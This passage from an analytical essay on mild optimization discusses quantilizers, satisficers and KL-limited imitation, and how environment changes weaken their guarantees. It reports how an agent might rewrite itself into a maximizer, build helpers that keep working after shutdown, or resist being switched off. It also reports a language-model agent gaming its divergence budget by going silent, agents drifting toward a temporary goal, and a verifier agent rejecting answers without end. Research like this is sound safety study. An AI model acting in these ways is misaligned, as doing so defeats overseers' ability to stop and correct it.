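Taylor also showed that an agent that is free to do nothing should act only if its guaranteed performance is above zero. In the earlier comparison with imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guaranteed 14 − k/q and imitation guaranteed 10 − k, where k is the average hidden harm of the demonstrations. If a change raises k from 0.1 to 2, the quantilizer's guarantee falls from 13 to −6, while imitation still guarantees 8. At k = 12, imitation guarantees only −2, so doing nothing is better. The rule is sensible, but applying it after a change requires someone to notice that k has risen.

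The usual ways of measuring a proxy's error don't account for a change in the environment. In *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) proposes setting the amount of optimization from a generalization bound, an upper limit on how wrong the proxy is on average. The simplest way to get one is to hold back some labelled examples, test the proxy on them and add a margin for chance. This assumes that the held-back examples come from the same distribution as the cases the agent will meet, which may not be true after a change. The bound can be much higher than the true error. Gillen cites a theoretical limit of about 16% on the error of a program that reads handwritten digits, whose true error was about 1.8%. A gap like that may absorb a small change, but it isn't chosen to cover one, so it offers little assurance.

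### Out-of-date estimates

The agent's ranking of actions can also go out of date. Taylor suggests measuring an action's harm by how much worse it is than doing nothing. On that measure, the bound holds for any ranking, even a random one, because the proof doesn't depend on it. But an outdated ranking lowers the agent's performance. Suppose ten equally likely actions are worth 1 to 10 and q = 0.1, so the agent always takes the action worth 10. If a change reverses the order and the agent doesn't update its ranking, it gets 1 every time, while an imitator averages 5.5 both before and after the change.

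A quantilizer that ranks plans by outdated estimates can still increase the actual harm up to the bound. In the four-plan example, plan D's value fell from 20 to −50. The base distribution chose D a quarter of the time, for an average loss of 12.5. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 chose it half the time, for an average loss of 25, which is double the loss and the most the bound allows. With updated estimates, the quantilizer would have avoided D, though the bound would have been the same.

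(Some versions of the theory instead count as harm the amount by which the score overestimates an action. Stale estimates then raise the base distribution's harm directly. The overestimates in the example are 5 for plan C and 70 for plan D, which average 18.75 over the four plans. Doubling this and subtracting it from the quantilizer's estimated 13.5 gives −24, its actual result.)

### A cut-off in the wrong place

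Stuart Armstrong, who defined the expected-utility satisficer, has examined how quantilizers fail by comparing each action's proxy score with its hidden harm. In the favourable case, most actions are mediocre and do little harm, a smaller group scores well and also does little harm, and a very small group scores highest but does enormous harm. Quantilizing works if the top fraction q of actions, from which the quantilizer samples, includes much of the second group. If q is too large, mediocre actions outnumber the good ones, and if it is too small, only the harmful ones remain.

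In an invented example, q stays fixed while the sizes of these groups change. At first, 90% of actions are mediocre, 9.9% are good and 0.1% are harmful, with the harmful ones ranked highest. After the environment changes, the harmful group grows to 1% and the good group shrinks to 9%.

| q | Chance of a harmful action before | Chance of a harmful action after | Chance of a mediocre action (before and after) |
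| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The designer's choice of q = 0.1 was good under the old conditions, but the chance of harm has since risen tenfold even though the agent has not changed.

Armstrong also describes a case where the only way to score well is to incur a high cost. In that case, no value of q that optimizes more than imitation does is much use, and Armstrong blames the proxy rather than the quantilizer. A change in the environment can turn the favourable case into this one, for instance if a new rule makes every honest way of earning points unprofitable.

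Armstrong considers an alternative that chooses among actions whose scores come within some percentage of the maximum. This lets in fewer mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only harmful ones. It also seems less robust to changes in the environment. If the best score is 100 and the agent accepts anything above 90, a newly discovered exploit worth 1,000 raises the threshold to 900, and the exploit may be the only action that passes. An ordinary quantilizer would choose the exploit with at most 1/q times its base probability.

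Armstrong also suggests making sure that a safe and effective plan exists. For example, the designers could ask for a single paperclip, cap the utility at one, and leave steel and simple machinery within reach. If people can see how to make the paperclip safely, many similar safe plans probably rank near the top. This approach relies on people's predictions about that particular setting, so they would have to check again if the setting changed.

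### Twenty steps instead of one

When the agent makes a series of choices rather than one, how much protection quantilizing gives depends on whether the agent quantilizes each step or the complete plan. With q = 0.1, quantilizing the complete plan can make a particular 20-step sequence at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, while quantilizing each step can make it up to 10^20 times as likely. Even with q = 0.5, quantilizing each step can make the sequence up to 2^20, or about a million, times as likely.

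Taylor illustrates the difference between joint and separate quantilizing with two games in which a player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution picks every number with equal probability, and q is 0.125. An agent that quantilizes the pair draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. An agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers of at least 0.875, which the base distribution does one time in 64. If all the harm comes from such pairs, separate quantilizing causes 64 times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and joint quantilizing causes 8 times as much.

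Quantilizing each step separately is acceptable if harm adds up from step to step, because then each step's expected harm is at most 1/q times its base level, and so is the total. Taylor suspects that quantilizing separately is usually safe, but describes a case where it could be very dangerous to assume that harm adds up. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution does each half the time. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million entries it runs the file as a program. Quantilizing can't make any single trade more than twice as likely as it is under the base distribution, yet a particular sequence of trades would write and launch a dangerous AI. The assumption that harm adds up might have been correct for years before somebody installed the second computer.

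Quantilizing whole plans avoids the assumption. Gillen points out that the agent can still draw the 20 actions one at a time, taking the first from the distribution over whole plans, then the second given the first, and so on. Carey treats the options as policies, rules that give an action for every situation, so the agent can respond to events as they occur.

The guarantee covers the events the policy was able to take into account. After a change that the agent left out of its model, it must either follow an outdated plan or choose again from its current situation. Each new round of quantilizing loosens the limit by another factor of 1/q. With q = 0.1, an agent that plans once and replans twice can make a sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

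### Kosoy's version for Markov decision processes

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, and in the work that preceded it, builds a quantilizer for a Markov decision process. This is a standard model of repeated choice with a set of states, a reward for each state, and fixed probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. Each state also carries an unknown penalty, which is never negative. The designers assume that a reference policy, such as a person's routine, incurs a small penalty on average. The "quantilal" policy is the one with the highest guaranteed value, which works out as:

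average reward − η × (largest ratio of the policy's time in a state to the reference policy's time there)

The number η sets how much the hidden penalty matters. The ratio appears because, in the worst case, the whole penalty applies to the state that the agent visits most disproportionately. Later visits count less toward "time" than earlier ones.

Suppose a maintenance worker spends 89% of the time in a corridor (reward 0), 10% in a workshop (reward 20) and 1% in a boiler room (reward 30), and η = 1. The worker's routine earns an average reward of 2.3 and has a ratio of 1, so its guarantee is 2.3 − 1 = 1.3. A robot that splits its time equally between the corridor and the workshop earns 10. It is in the workshop 5 times as much as the worker, which gives a ratio of 5, so its guarantee is 10 − 5 = 5. A robot that splits its time equally between the workshop and the boiler room earns 25,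 but it is in the boiler room 50 times as much as the worker, so its guarantee is 25 − 50 = −25.

This avoids the factor of (1/q)^20 because penalties belong to states and add up over time. For the same reason, it does not cover harm that comes from a pattern of actions, as in the trading example, unless the state description includes the history so far. Kosoy proved that with geometric discounting the policy can depend on the current state alone, although it may have to randomize. Kosoy also showed that an algorithm can find an exact solution in polynomial time, so quantilizing in this setting is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimizing.

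But a change in the environment can do more damage here than in the single-choice case, because the ratio depends on where actions lead. Suppose the workshop has a main door and a side door that lead to the same room. People nearly always use the main door, while the robot uses the side door. Then builders rearrange the building so that the side door leads to the boiler room. If the robot carries on as before, it spends half its time there, compared with about 1% for people. Its ratio rises from 5 to 50, and its guaranteed value falls from 5 to 15 − 50 = −35. A quantilizer that sampled from people's own choices of door would have had a limit on how often it used the side door.

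Kosoy proved that the best guaranteed value varies continuously with the rewards and the transition probabilities, so an agent that recalculates its policy after a small change can guarantee nearly as much as before. That result requires the agent to know the new probabilities. Kosoy left the case where the agent must learn about its environment to later work.

### Updating the base distribution

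When the base distribution is outdated, the agent can learn a new one, but after a while the most plentiful recent data may come from the agent itself. If an agent with q = 0.1 learns from that data, it draws from the top tenth of its previous top tenth, which is the top hundredth of what people did. In the worst case, a disaster that people caused once in 10,000 times can rise to once in 1,000, then once in 100, then once in 10, and then every time. Each round satisfies the bound, but only relative to the round before. A more cautious setting only delays this, since ten rounds with q = 0.5 leave the top 1/1,024 of the original distribution.

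Mixing in human data helps, but it has to be most of the data. If q = 0.1 and the agent's own behaviour makes up 5% of each new base distribution, with the other 95% coming from people, the calculation settles down. No action ever becomes more than 1.9 times as likely in the base distribution as it is among people, so the quantilizer never makes it more than 19 times as likely. If the agent's share reaches 10%, the limit grows without end. (The human part must also be genuinely human, which it isn't if people have begun copying the agent.)

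Learning only from people avoids the compounding but takes time. To be 95% confident that ordinary behaviour leads to disaster less than once in 10,000 times, designers need about 30,000 observations without a disaster, all from after the change. If the environment changes again before they collect these, they never regain their original assurance. There are also few samples at the top of the ranking. Carey had 3,835 demonstrations for the hopping robot, so the top 1% contains only about 38.

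### When the base distribution is a learned imitator

In practice, designers would probably sample from a generative model trained on human actions rather than from recordings. Jermyn (2022) suggests this in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, noting that nobody knows how to write down a trusted base distribution explicitly. Such a model can respond to new conditions, but its predictions about them are partly guesswork. An imitator can also end up in unfamiliar conditions without any outside change. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes how small errors, such as a misaligned grasp, lead a robot into situations that its training didn't cover, so a low imitation error doesn't guarantee success in use.

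Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that keeping an agent close to an imitator gives weak protection in new situations. They study agents that maximize reward within a limit on KL divergence from an imitator. This is closely related to quantilizing, because both methods reweight a base distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best policy under a KL penalty is the base policy with each output's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward. A quantilizer uses a sharp cut-off instead.

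Part of the argument is that an agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the person. Suppose a person would never do X, but the imitator gives X a tiny probability because it is uncertain about what the person would do. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. Training usually ensures that the imitator gives reasonable probability to what the person does, but it does much less to ensure that the imitator gives no probability to what the person would never do.

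Their main theorem concerns events that have never happened before. The imitator is an idealized Bayesian learner that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, initially giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Suppose a hypothesis H fits the data well. An altered version says that the people will behave as H predicts until some unprecedented event occurs, and then pursue the reward as effectively as possible. The data can't favour either hypothesis before that event, because their predictions are identical until then. The altered one has less weight only because its program is longer, and it is not much longer if the event and the reward are simple to describe. If the difference is 20 bits, the altered hypothesis has about a millionth of H's weight.

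When the event occurs, an agent can therefore switch to all-out pursuit of the reward with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural). The divergence grows by almost nothing after the switch, because the imitator updates on the new behaviour and comes to assign it high probability. The people the imitator learned from might not behave that way under any circumstances.

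More training data hardly helps. As data accumulates, some simple events that had never happened do occur, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. A change in the environment is the kind of unprecedented event the theorem requires.

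A quantilizer that chooses only once is more tightly constrained than their agent. With q = 0.1, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to at most one in 100,000, and its divergence from the imitator is at most 2.3 nats. But if it quantilizes separately at each step, the divergence can grow by up to 2.3 nats per step. After nine steps, the total can exceed 20 nats, which is enough to make the one-in-a-million behaviour certain.

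Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, and it earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. Mixtral served as both the student and the imitator. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

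With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned the agent half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up many of the 20 nats, but later ones used few because Mixtral assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, it fell silent less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared transcripts and rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

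A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within its divergence limit relative to the model but exceeded that limit relative to real people. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often, so spreading a budget over more tokens gave no extra protection.

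The experiment supports the claim that simple, unhuman behaviour can avoid being very improbable under a learned imitator. It doesn't show an agent waiting for a new kind of event and then changing its behaviour. The teacher's silence was also unhelpful rather than dangerous. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their idealized learner is unrealistic, and that the experiment didn't confirm their claim that behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward tends to be simple.

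They propose an imitator that is pessimistic about what people would do. It keeps every hypothesis that still has substantial weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses put the chance that a driver would brake at 90%, 80% and 60%, and the chance of swerving at 10%, 20% and 40%. The pessimistic imitator gives braking 60% and swerving 10%, and uses the remaining 30% to ask a person for help. If one of the hypotheses is correct, no action gets more probability than the real driver would give it. A limit relative to this imitator therefore also holds relative to the driver, and the same reasoning would restore the quantilizer's factor of 1/q.

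In familiar conditions the hypotheses agree and the agent rarely asks. After a change they may disagree, and it asks more often, which is desirable if a person is available and there is time to wait. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues mention using a group of separately trained models, but are reluctant to recommend it where catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out a hypothesis that matters. Even the exact version only limits the agent's behaviour relative to what people would do. If people in the new environment cause a disaster once in 100 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that imitates them perfectly may still cause one once in 10 times.

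## Can a satisficer become a maximizer or build one?

A plain satisficer has no equivalent of the quantilizer's 1/q limit. It may accept any plan that reaches its threshold, and one such plan might be to turn itself into a maximizer or build one, which would remove whatever safety the original design offered.

### Armstrong's argument

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong compares a satisficer with an otherwise identical maximizer, both with utility function U. The maximizer chooses the option with the highest expected U, so wherever the two choose differently, its choice has the higher expected U. Expected U is therefore at least as high with the maximizer in the world as with the satisficer.

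Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips has found a plan that would produce ten. It can buy wire, rent a machine and follow the plan, or it can rewrite itself as a maximizer, which will follow the same plan or a better one. Both options meet the threshold, but if the plan is complicated and the rewriting takes a few lines of code, rewriting is easier. Armstrong concluded that, unless programmers very carefully rule this out, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

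The conclusion depends on several premises. The agent must be able to change its own code or write new agents easily, and its design must not forbid this. Its threshold must apply to expected utility. The new maximizer must also pursue the same U with at least the same skill, which is hard to ensure when an agent rewrites its own reasoning. Armstrong allows one exception, where other agents punish it for being a maximizer. This exception could matter in practice because, as one commenter pointed out, trying to take over the world would arouse opposition and might fail, whereas modest demands are more likely to succeed.

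An agent that only checks whether plans pass a threshold has no reason to favour the easier ones. It would favour them if its search came across short plans first, or if its designers told it to pick the passing plan that takes the least effort. Designers might well give that instruction, hoping for an agent that does no more than necessary.

### A game show with a threshold of nine

So far the satisficer may rewrite itself but doesn't have to. A commenter called BruceyB described a case where rewriting is the only option that meets the satisficer's threshold. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10.

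Sally can predict her own behaviour. Once she has won the toss, 9 paperclips meet her threshold, so she will take them. Before the toss, her options are therefore worth:

- staying a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
- becoming a maximizer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only a maximizer would average 9, so she rewrites herself as one before the show starts. The problem is that she uses the same threshold of 9 before and after the toss. To average 9, she needs 10 whenever she wins, but after winning she would accept 9.

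The result is different if Sally caps the utility of each outcome at 9. Ten paperclips then count as nine, so becoming a maximizer also scores 8.5 and gains her nothing. In other cases it would leave her worse off, because a maximizer would accept the 10^-100 gamble that a capped-utility satisficer rejects. But a capped-utility satisficer always wants to be more certain of reaching its cap, so it has a reason to build a helper that would slightly raise its chance of getting nine paperclips.

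A search-and-stop satisficer rewrites itself only if rewriting is among the options it examines. A program that searches advertisements for flats will never find that option, but one that searches possible computer code might. On the game show, the satisficer would reject staying as it is and accept rewriting itself. With a threshold of 8.5, both options would pass, and it would take whichever it examined first.

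Sally could also choose a strategy for the whole show instead of one move at a time. She could then decide in advance to turn down the 9 paperclips, without rewriting anything. Armstrong accepted this point but added that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. It wouldn't always do so, because with a threshold of 8.75, Sally could toss a second coin to decide whether to turn down the 9, which averages ½ × 8 + ½ × 9.5 = 8.75. Another commenter noted that when several strategies meet the threshold, the satisficer can still use its original way of choosing among them.

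Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, proved a related result for maximizers that choose a whole policy at once. For every policy that includes self-modification, they construct one that has the same outward behaviour without it. If the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The same reasoning covers a satisficer, because either both policies meet its threshold or neither does. A satisficer therefore doesn't need to rewrite its code, but it may still act just as a maximizer would. Demski and colleagues also say that a powerful agent can't feasibly choose its whole policy in one computation. Armstrong suggested that a satisficer unable to work out every strategy in advance might rewrite itself as a maximizer as a precaution.

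### Why satisficing may not last

An agent is *reflectively stable* in some respect if, when it builds a successor or changes its own code, it only produces agents that think the same way in that respect. The reference entry *Reflective stability* gives the example of an agent that values only paperclips, which is stable in its values because it only tries to build other agents that value paperclips. *Reflective consistency* is weaker and requires only that the agent can approve of agents like itself.

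Arbital's *Other-izing*, a wiki entry on the search for an alternative to maximizing, describes satisficing as consistent but not stable. A satisficer approves of another satisficer or a maximizer if it expects that agent to reach the threshold. Armstrong's 2017 post *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* argues that satisficers are not even consistent, because in some situations they prefer to become maximizers. The game show is one such situation, since Sally can't approve of staying as she is.

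Maximizers tend to keep their goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved that an agent's ability to rewrite itself at any time is harmless if the agent foresees the effects of rewriting and judges them by its current utility function. In one of their examples, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The program would make the change if it judged the future by the new function, which would count the result as a perfect success, but not if it judged by its current one, because its later self would have no reason to win at chess.

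That protection fails for an agent that accepts slightly less than the best, as Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. Their "ε-optimizer" takes any option whose expected utility is within ε of the highest. It can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. By step t, self-modification may have reduced the agent's expected future utility by as much as:

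ε/γ^(t−1)

The loss can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), the most the agent could ever earn. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit on the loss is about 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45 and the full 10 at step 67. The agent accepts a loss of 10 at step 67 because, discounted to the first step, it is 10 × 0.9^66, just under 0.01. Tětek and colleagues proved that losses close to the limit can occur, but they don't claim that every such agent would lose that much.

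An expected-utility satisficer whose threshold is 0.01 below the best attainable score is an agent of this kind, and a lower threshold leaves more room for loss. So a satisficer could also modify itself into an agent that is much worse at its job. By contrast, the ability to self-modify doesn't increase the worst-case loss of a perfect optimizer whose utility function or model of the world is slightly wrong.

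### Permission and preference

Several commenters thought Armstrong had shown only that a satisficer may become a maximizer, not that it wants to. One asked whether a satisficer already above its threshold wouldn't be content to remain one. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer meets the threshold, whereas staying a satisficer might not, since an agent that could meet it without changing would never get anything done. This is a good answer if the alternative is to sit idle, but making ten paperclips in the ordinary way also meets the threshold, so "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong except in cases like the game show.

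Permission to become a maximizer can still be dangerous if the agent makes many decisions. Suppose that each time it chooses a plan, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the plan turns it into a maximizer. After 1,000 decisions, the chance that it has become one is 63%. The change is also hard to reverse, because a maximizer has no reason to become a satisficer again if that would lower its expected utility.

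A rule for breaking ties would help. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers requiring a strict increase in value before an agent modifies itself, since otherwise the effort brings no improvement. If a satisficer gives no extra value to outcomes above its threshold, this rule would stop it from modifying itself once it reached that threshold. Sally would still rewrite herself, because doing so takes her from 8.5 to 9. The rule also wouldn't stop a satisficer from building a separate agent, unless its designers counted that as self-modification.

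Another commenter suggested giving the agent several requirements, because maximizing one thing could destroy its chances of getting enough of another. Armstrong answered that several thresholds can be combined into one. An agent that needs nine paperclips and four staples can calculate how far each count is above or below its requirement, use the lower result as its score, and require that score to average above zero. An agent that maximized this score would still meet the requirement. The commenter replied that people care about hundreds or thousands of things, and that a plan that secured many of them would be less likely to ruin the rest. That is plausible, but the protection would come mainly from the list of requirements, not from satisficing.

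### Helpers that keep going

An agent that is banned from modifying itself can still build another machine. Tim Tyler, commenting on Armstrong's post, considered this the real problem. A simple way to reach a threshold is often to build a helper that gathers as many resources as it can. The helper may continue after the threshold is reached, so the satisficer would appear to have finished while the work went on elsewhere. Another commenter added that the helper could be extremely dangerous without being a maximizer, for example if it made paperclips and copies of itself.

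It is hard to say which helpers a ban should cover. *Mild optimization*, a reference entry last edited in February 2025, points out that even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a particular state. An agent's reasoning also includes many steps where taking the highest-ranked solution is as easy as taking a random good one, so the agent could become more of a maximizer without a complete rewrite or a separate successor.

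Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, had earlier proposed ways to switch off an agent that might have many helpers. The agent would count the helpers it builds as part of itself, so that switching it off includes switching them off, and it would tell any subcontractors to stop. Before switching off, it would also go through an inactive period in which its utility depended on not doing its previous work, which would give it a reason to call in its helpers. Tyler expected these steps to be "pretty effective", but saw a dilemma over how far ahead the agent should look. If it cares what happens after it stops, it has a reason to leave helpers behind to manage the world, but if it doesn't care, it has no reason to avoid leaving problems behind.

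Later work is less optimistic. In Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a simulated agent that makes petrol cars can build a second assembly line and put a sub-agent in charge of it. One version of the main agent was indifferent about building a sub-agent that would not stop on command, though a modified version avoided it. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a safety mechanism that shuts an agent down when the combined power of the agent and its sub-agents exceeds a limit. If they exceed it only after a sub-agent has started, the mechanism stops the main agent but not the sub-agent. The main agent would have built the sub-agent to raise the main agent's score, so the sub-agent probably wouldn't contain the mechanism. Holtman called the general problem of stopping sub-agents unsolved.

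*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of ways to limit an agent's effects, distinguishes limits on what an agent itself can do, which needn't apply to the agents it creates, from limits on the state of the world, which apply whoever brings that state about. A satisficer's restraint is a limit on how it chooses, so the agents it creates don't automatically share it.

A quantilizer has some protection because its usual limit also applies to building an unrestrained maximizer, which people doing its job would rarely do. That protection would weaken if people handed over more of their work to powerful software agents.

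### Agents with an upper limit as well

In 2017, Armstrong described agents that don't generally turn into maximizers because they have an upper limit on expected utility as well as a lower one. *Agents that don't become maximisers* explains why a lower limit alone isn't enough. Raising expected utility can never take a satisficer below its lower limit, so maximizing is always permissible if anything is. If there is also an upper limit, maximizing can exceed it and so be impermissible.

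In Armstrong's example, an agent has three actions worth 0, 5 and 10, and must keep its expected utility between 4 and 6. One action will disappear at random, and the agent will choose between the other two. The table gives its results under four rules.

| Rule | 0 or 5 left | 5 or 10 left | 0 or 10 left | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the higher | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Take the lower | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 |
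| Prefer 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Choose at random | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |

The third rule is cyclic, so no maximizer would follow it. A maximizer ranks the actions, and none of the six possible rankings gives an average between 4 and 6.

Another example shows that the upper limit must be low enough to rule out maximizing. The agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1, picks one, and receives that amount. Picking at random averages ½, while always picking the higher number averages ⅔. If the agent has to keep its average very close to ½, it can't maximize. If it has to keep its average very close to ⅔, it must maximize or come very close. Designers therefore need to know roughly what a maximizer would achieve to set a limit that excludes one.

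Because these agents' limits apply to an average, they can mix an extreme plan with deliberate failure. An agent that must average between 9 and 11 paperclips could make ten. It could also take a 1 in 100,000 chance of launching a factory that makes a million, and otherwise do nothing, which also averages ten. Armstrong conceded in the comments that such an agent isn't really better than a satisficer in this respect. One commenter suggested limiting the variance too, which would exclude this gamble.

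The design may also turn into a maximizer of a different goal. If there is no uncertainty, the agent can replace its goal with a score of 1 for landing within the limits and 0 for missing them, then maximize that score. Armstrong called the design highly unstable and expected it to change into something else very quickly.

The agent may even prefer to avoid information. Suppose it needs an expected utility between 4 and 6, and its situation is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, whatever it does. Its expected utility is 5, which is within the limits. If it read a report revealing the true value, its expected utility would move to 0 or 10, both outside the limits. If the agent can rewrite itself beforehand, it can make itself ignore the news, so reading the report does no harm. Otherwise it does better to leave the report unread. A commenter imagined a more extreme case, in which an agent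 arranges for the right expected utility and then destroys itself so that nothing can change that utility.

Armstrong wrote that the design with two limits was not directly useful for anything. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a later project to find agents that don't depend on maximizing an objective at all.

### What a changing environment adds

Armstrong's argument doesn't mention changing environments, so applying it to them is an inference. An agent comfortably above its threshold doesn't need to become a maximizer, and a tie-breaking rule like Hibbard's might be enough to stop it from becoming one. That protection can disappear if the environment gets worse. Suppose the threshold is 9, and the agent's expected score is 10 with its ordinary plan and 12 if it maximizes. If worse conditions lower those scores to 7 and 9.3, only maximizing meets the threshold,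 and the agent is in the same position as Sally.

If conditions are so bad that even maximizing yields an expected utility of only 8, no option meets the threshold s. But an agent that scores its options by min(E[U], s) still prefers maximizing, because below s a higher expected utility always scores better. One of Armstrong's commenters observed that a satisficer short of its target could make the same decisions as a maximizer. So an expected-utility satisficer may behave mildly in good conditions but maximize when they worsen, unless something lowers its threshold.

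The agent may have this motive before anything has changed, since its expected utility already takes account of the future. Suppose its ordinary plan would score 10 in good conditions and 4 in bad ones, and there is a 30% chance that conditions will deteriorate. The plan's expected score is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, which is below the agent's threshold. If building a helper would secure 12 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, the expected score rises to 10.2, which meets the threshold.

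Armstrong predicted that an agent required to stay above its threshold in future would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the required level. No new information would then arrive to lower its expected utility, but the agent would be useless for dealing with change.

An upper limit can also stop working when conditions change. A lower limit of 9 and an upper limit of 11 rule out maximizing if a maximizer would achieve 20. But if a change reduces the best possible result to 10, maximizing falls within the limits.

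Helpers may also outlast the conditions they were built for. For example, a system might have the job of keeping a reservoir at least 60% full. In a dry year, it builds a controller that pumps in as much water as possible, and the system's own goal is met once the level reaches 60%. When the rains return, the controller keeps pumping and the reservoir overflows. The designers may have changed the original system's instructions by then, but the controller still has its old goal. A controller that can find new sources of water when the old ones run dry is more robust, but also harder to stop.

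### Evidence from trained systems

No one seems to have demonstrated a trained satisficer turning itself into a maximizer or building one. *Mild optimization* describes both behaviors as hard to show in current machine learning or to represent faithfully in a toy problem. In a 2026 discussion, Jemal Young wrote that the idea of becoming a maximizer to reduce uncertainty "isn't empirically grounded, so far", and that models trained to be helpful "stop just fine".

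*What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, the post that began that discussion, mentions a different possibility, that training on a limited task might produce a model that internally pursues an unlimited goal because doing so happened to work well on the task. Young thought this possible but very unlikely. It would happen by accident during training, without a satisficer choosing it.

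The closest evidence concerns temporary goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents the overall goal of reducing emissions and a temporary goal of making a profit. When they should have returned to reducing emissions, all the agents except Claude 3.5 Sonnet were prone to drift substantially towards profit. They drifted more after a longer period of profit-seeking, and tended to drift more by failing to act than by acting.

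A similar failure occurs when several agents share a task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a verifier agent that repeatedly rejected other agents' answers. The extra rounds of revision used up resources and could turn a success into a failure.

These agents are evidence that a subgoal can persist after it stops being useful, as in the reservoir example. They aren't evidence that satisficers tend to create maximizers, because their designers hadn't given them a threshold on expected utility, and none of them rewrote itself or decided to build a maximizer.

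## Do satisficers seek power, and does uncertainty about the future make them?

A satisficer could be dangerous without building a maximizer if the plans that reach its threshold tend to involve resisting shutdown or gathering resources. Many researchers expect such behaviour from capable agents because staying switched on and holding resources help with almost any goal, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gave a formal version of this idea for agents that follow the best available policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the result doesn't depend on choosing the best option, and extended it to satisficers and some quantilizers.

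### Pac-Man's three outcomes

Their main example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. Surviving counts as seeking power because it leaves him more options, with two possible outcomes instead of one.

Suppose a utility function assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in some order. Death is worth 10 in two of the six possible orders, so a maximizer picks a fruit and survives in the other four. An agent that always picked the worst outcome would also survive in four.

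Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer chooses with equal probability among the outcomes whose expected utility reaches its threshold. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 qualify and the one worth 0 does not. If death is worth 0, only the two fruits qualify, so Pac-Man survives. If death is worth 10 or 5, it qualifies along with one fruit, and he has an even chance of dying. Of the six ways to assign the three values, two therefore make survival more likely than death, four make them equally likely, and none makes death more likely.

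The table adds some other rules, worked out in the same way.

| Rule | Orders favouring survival | Ties | Orders favouring death | Average chance of death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizer | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Random satisficer, threshold 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Random satisficer, threshold 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Random satisficer, threshold 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Search-and-stop satisficer that looks at death first, threshold 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2/3 |

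The average chance of death is the same in the first four rows because those rules depend only on each outcome's utility. Across all six orders, each outcome gets each utility equally often, so each is chosen a third of the time. Lowering the threshold spreads the deaths over more utility functions but doesn't change their average frequency.

A satisficer with a threshold of 0 accepts every option, so it picks at random. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers random choice too, so an agent can count as "power-seeking" here without trying to gain power.

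### Retargetability

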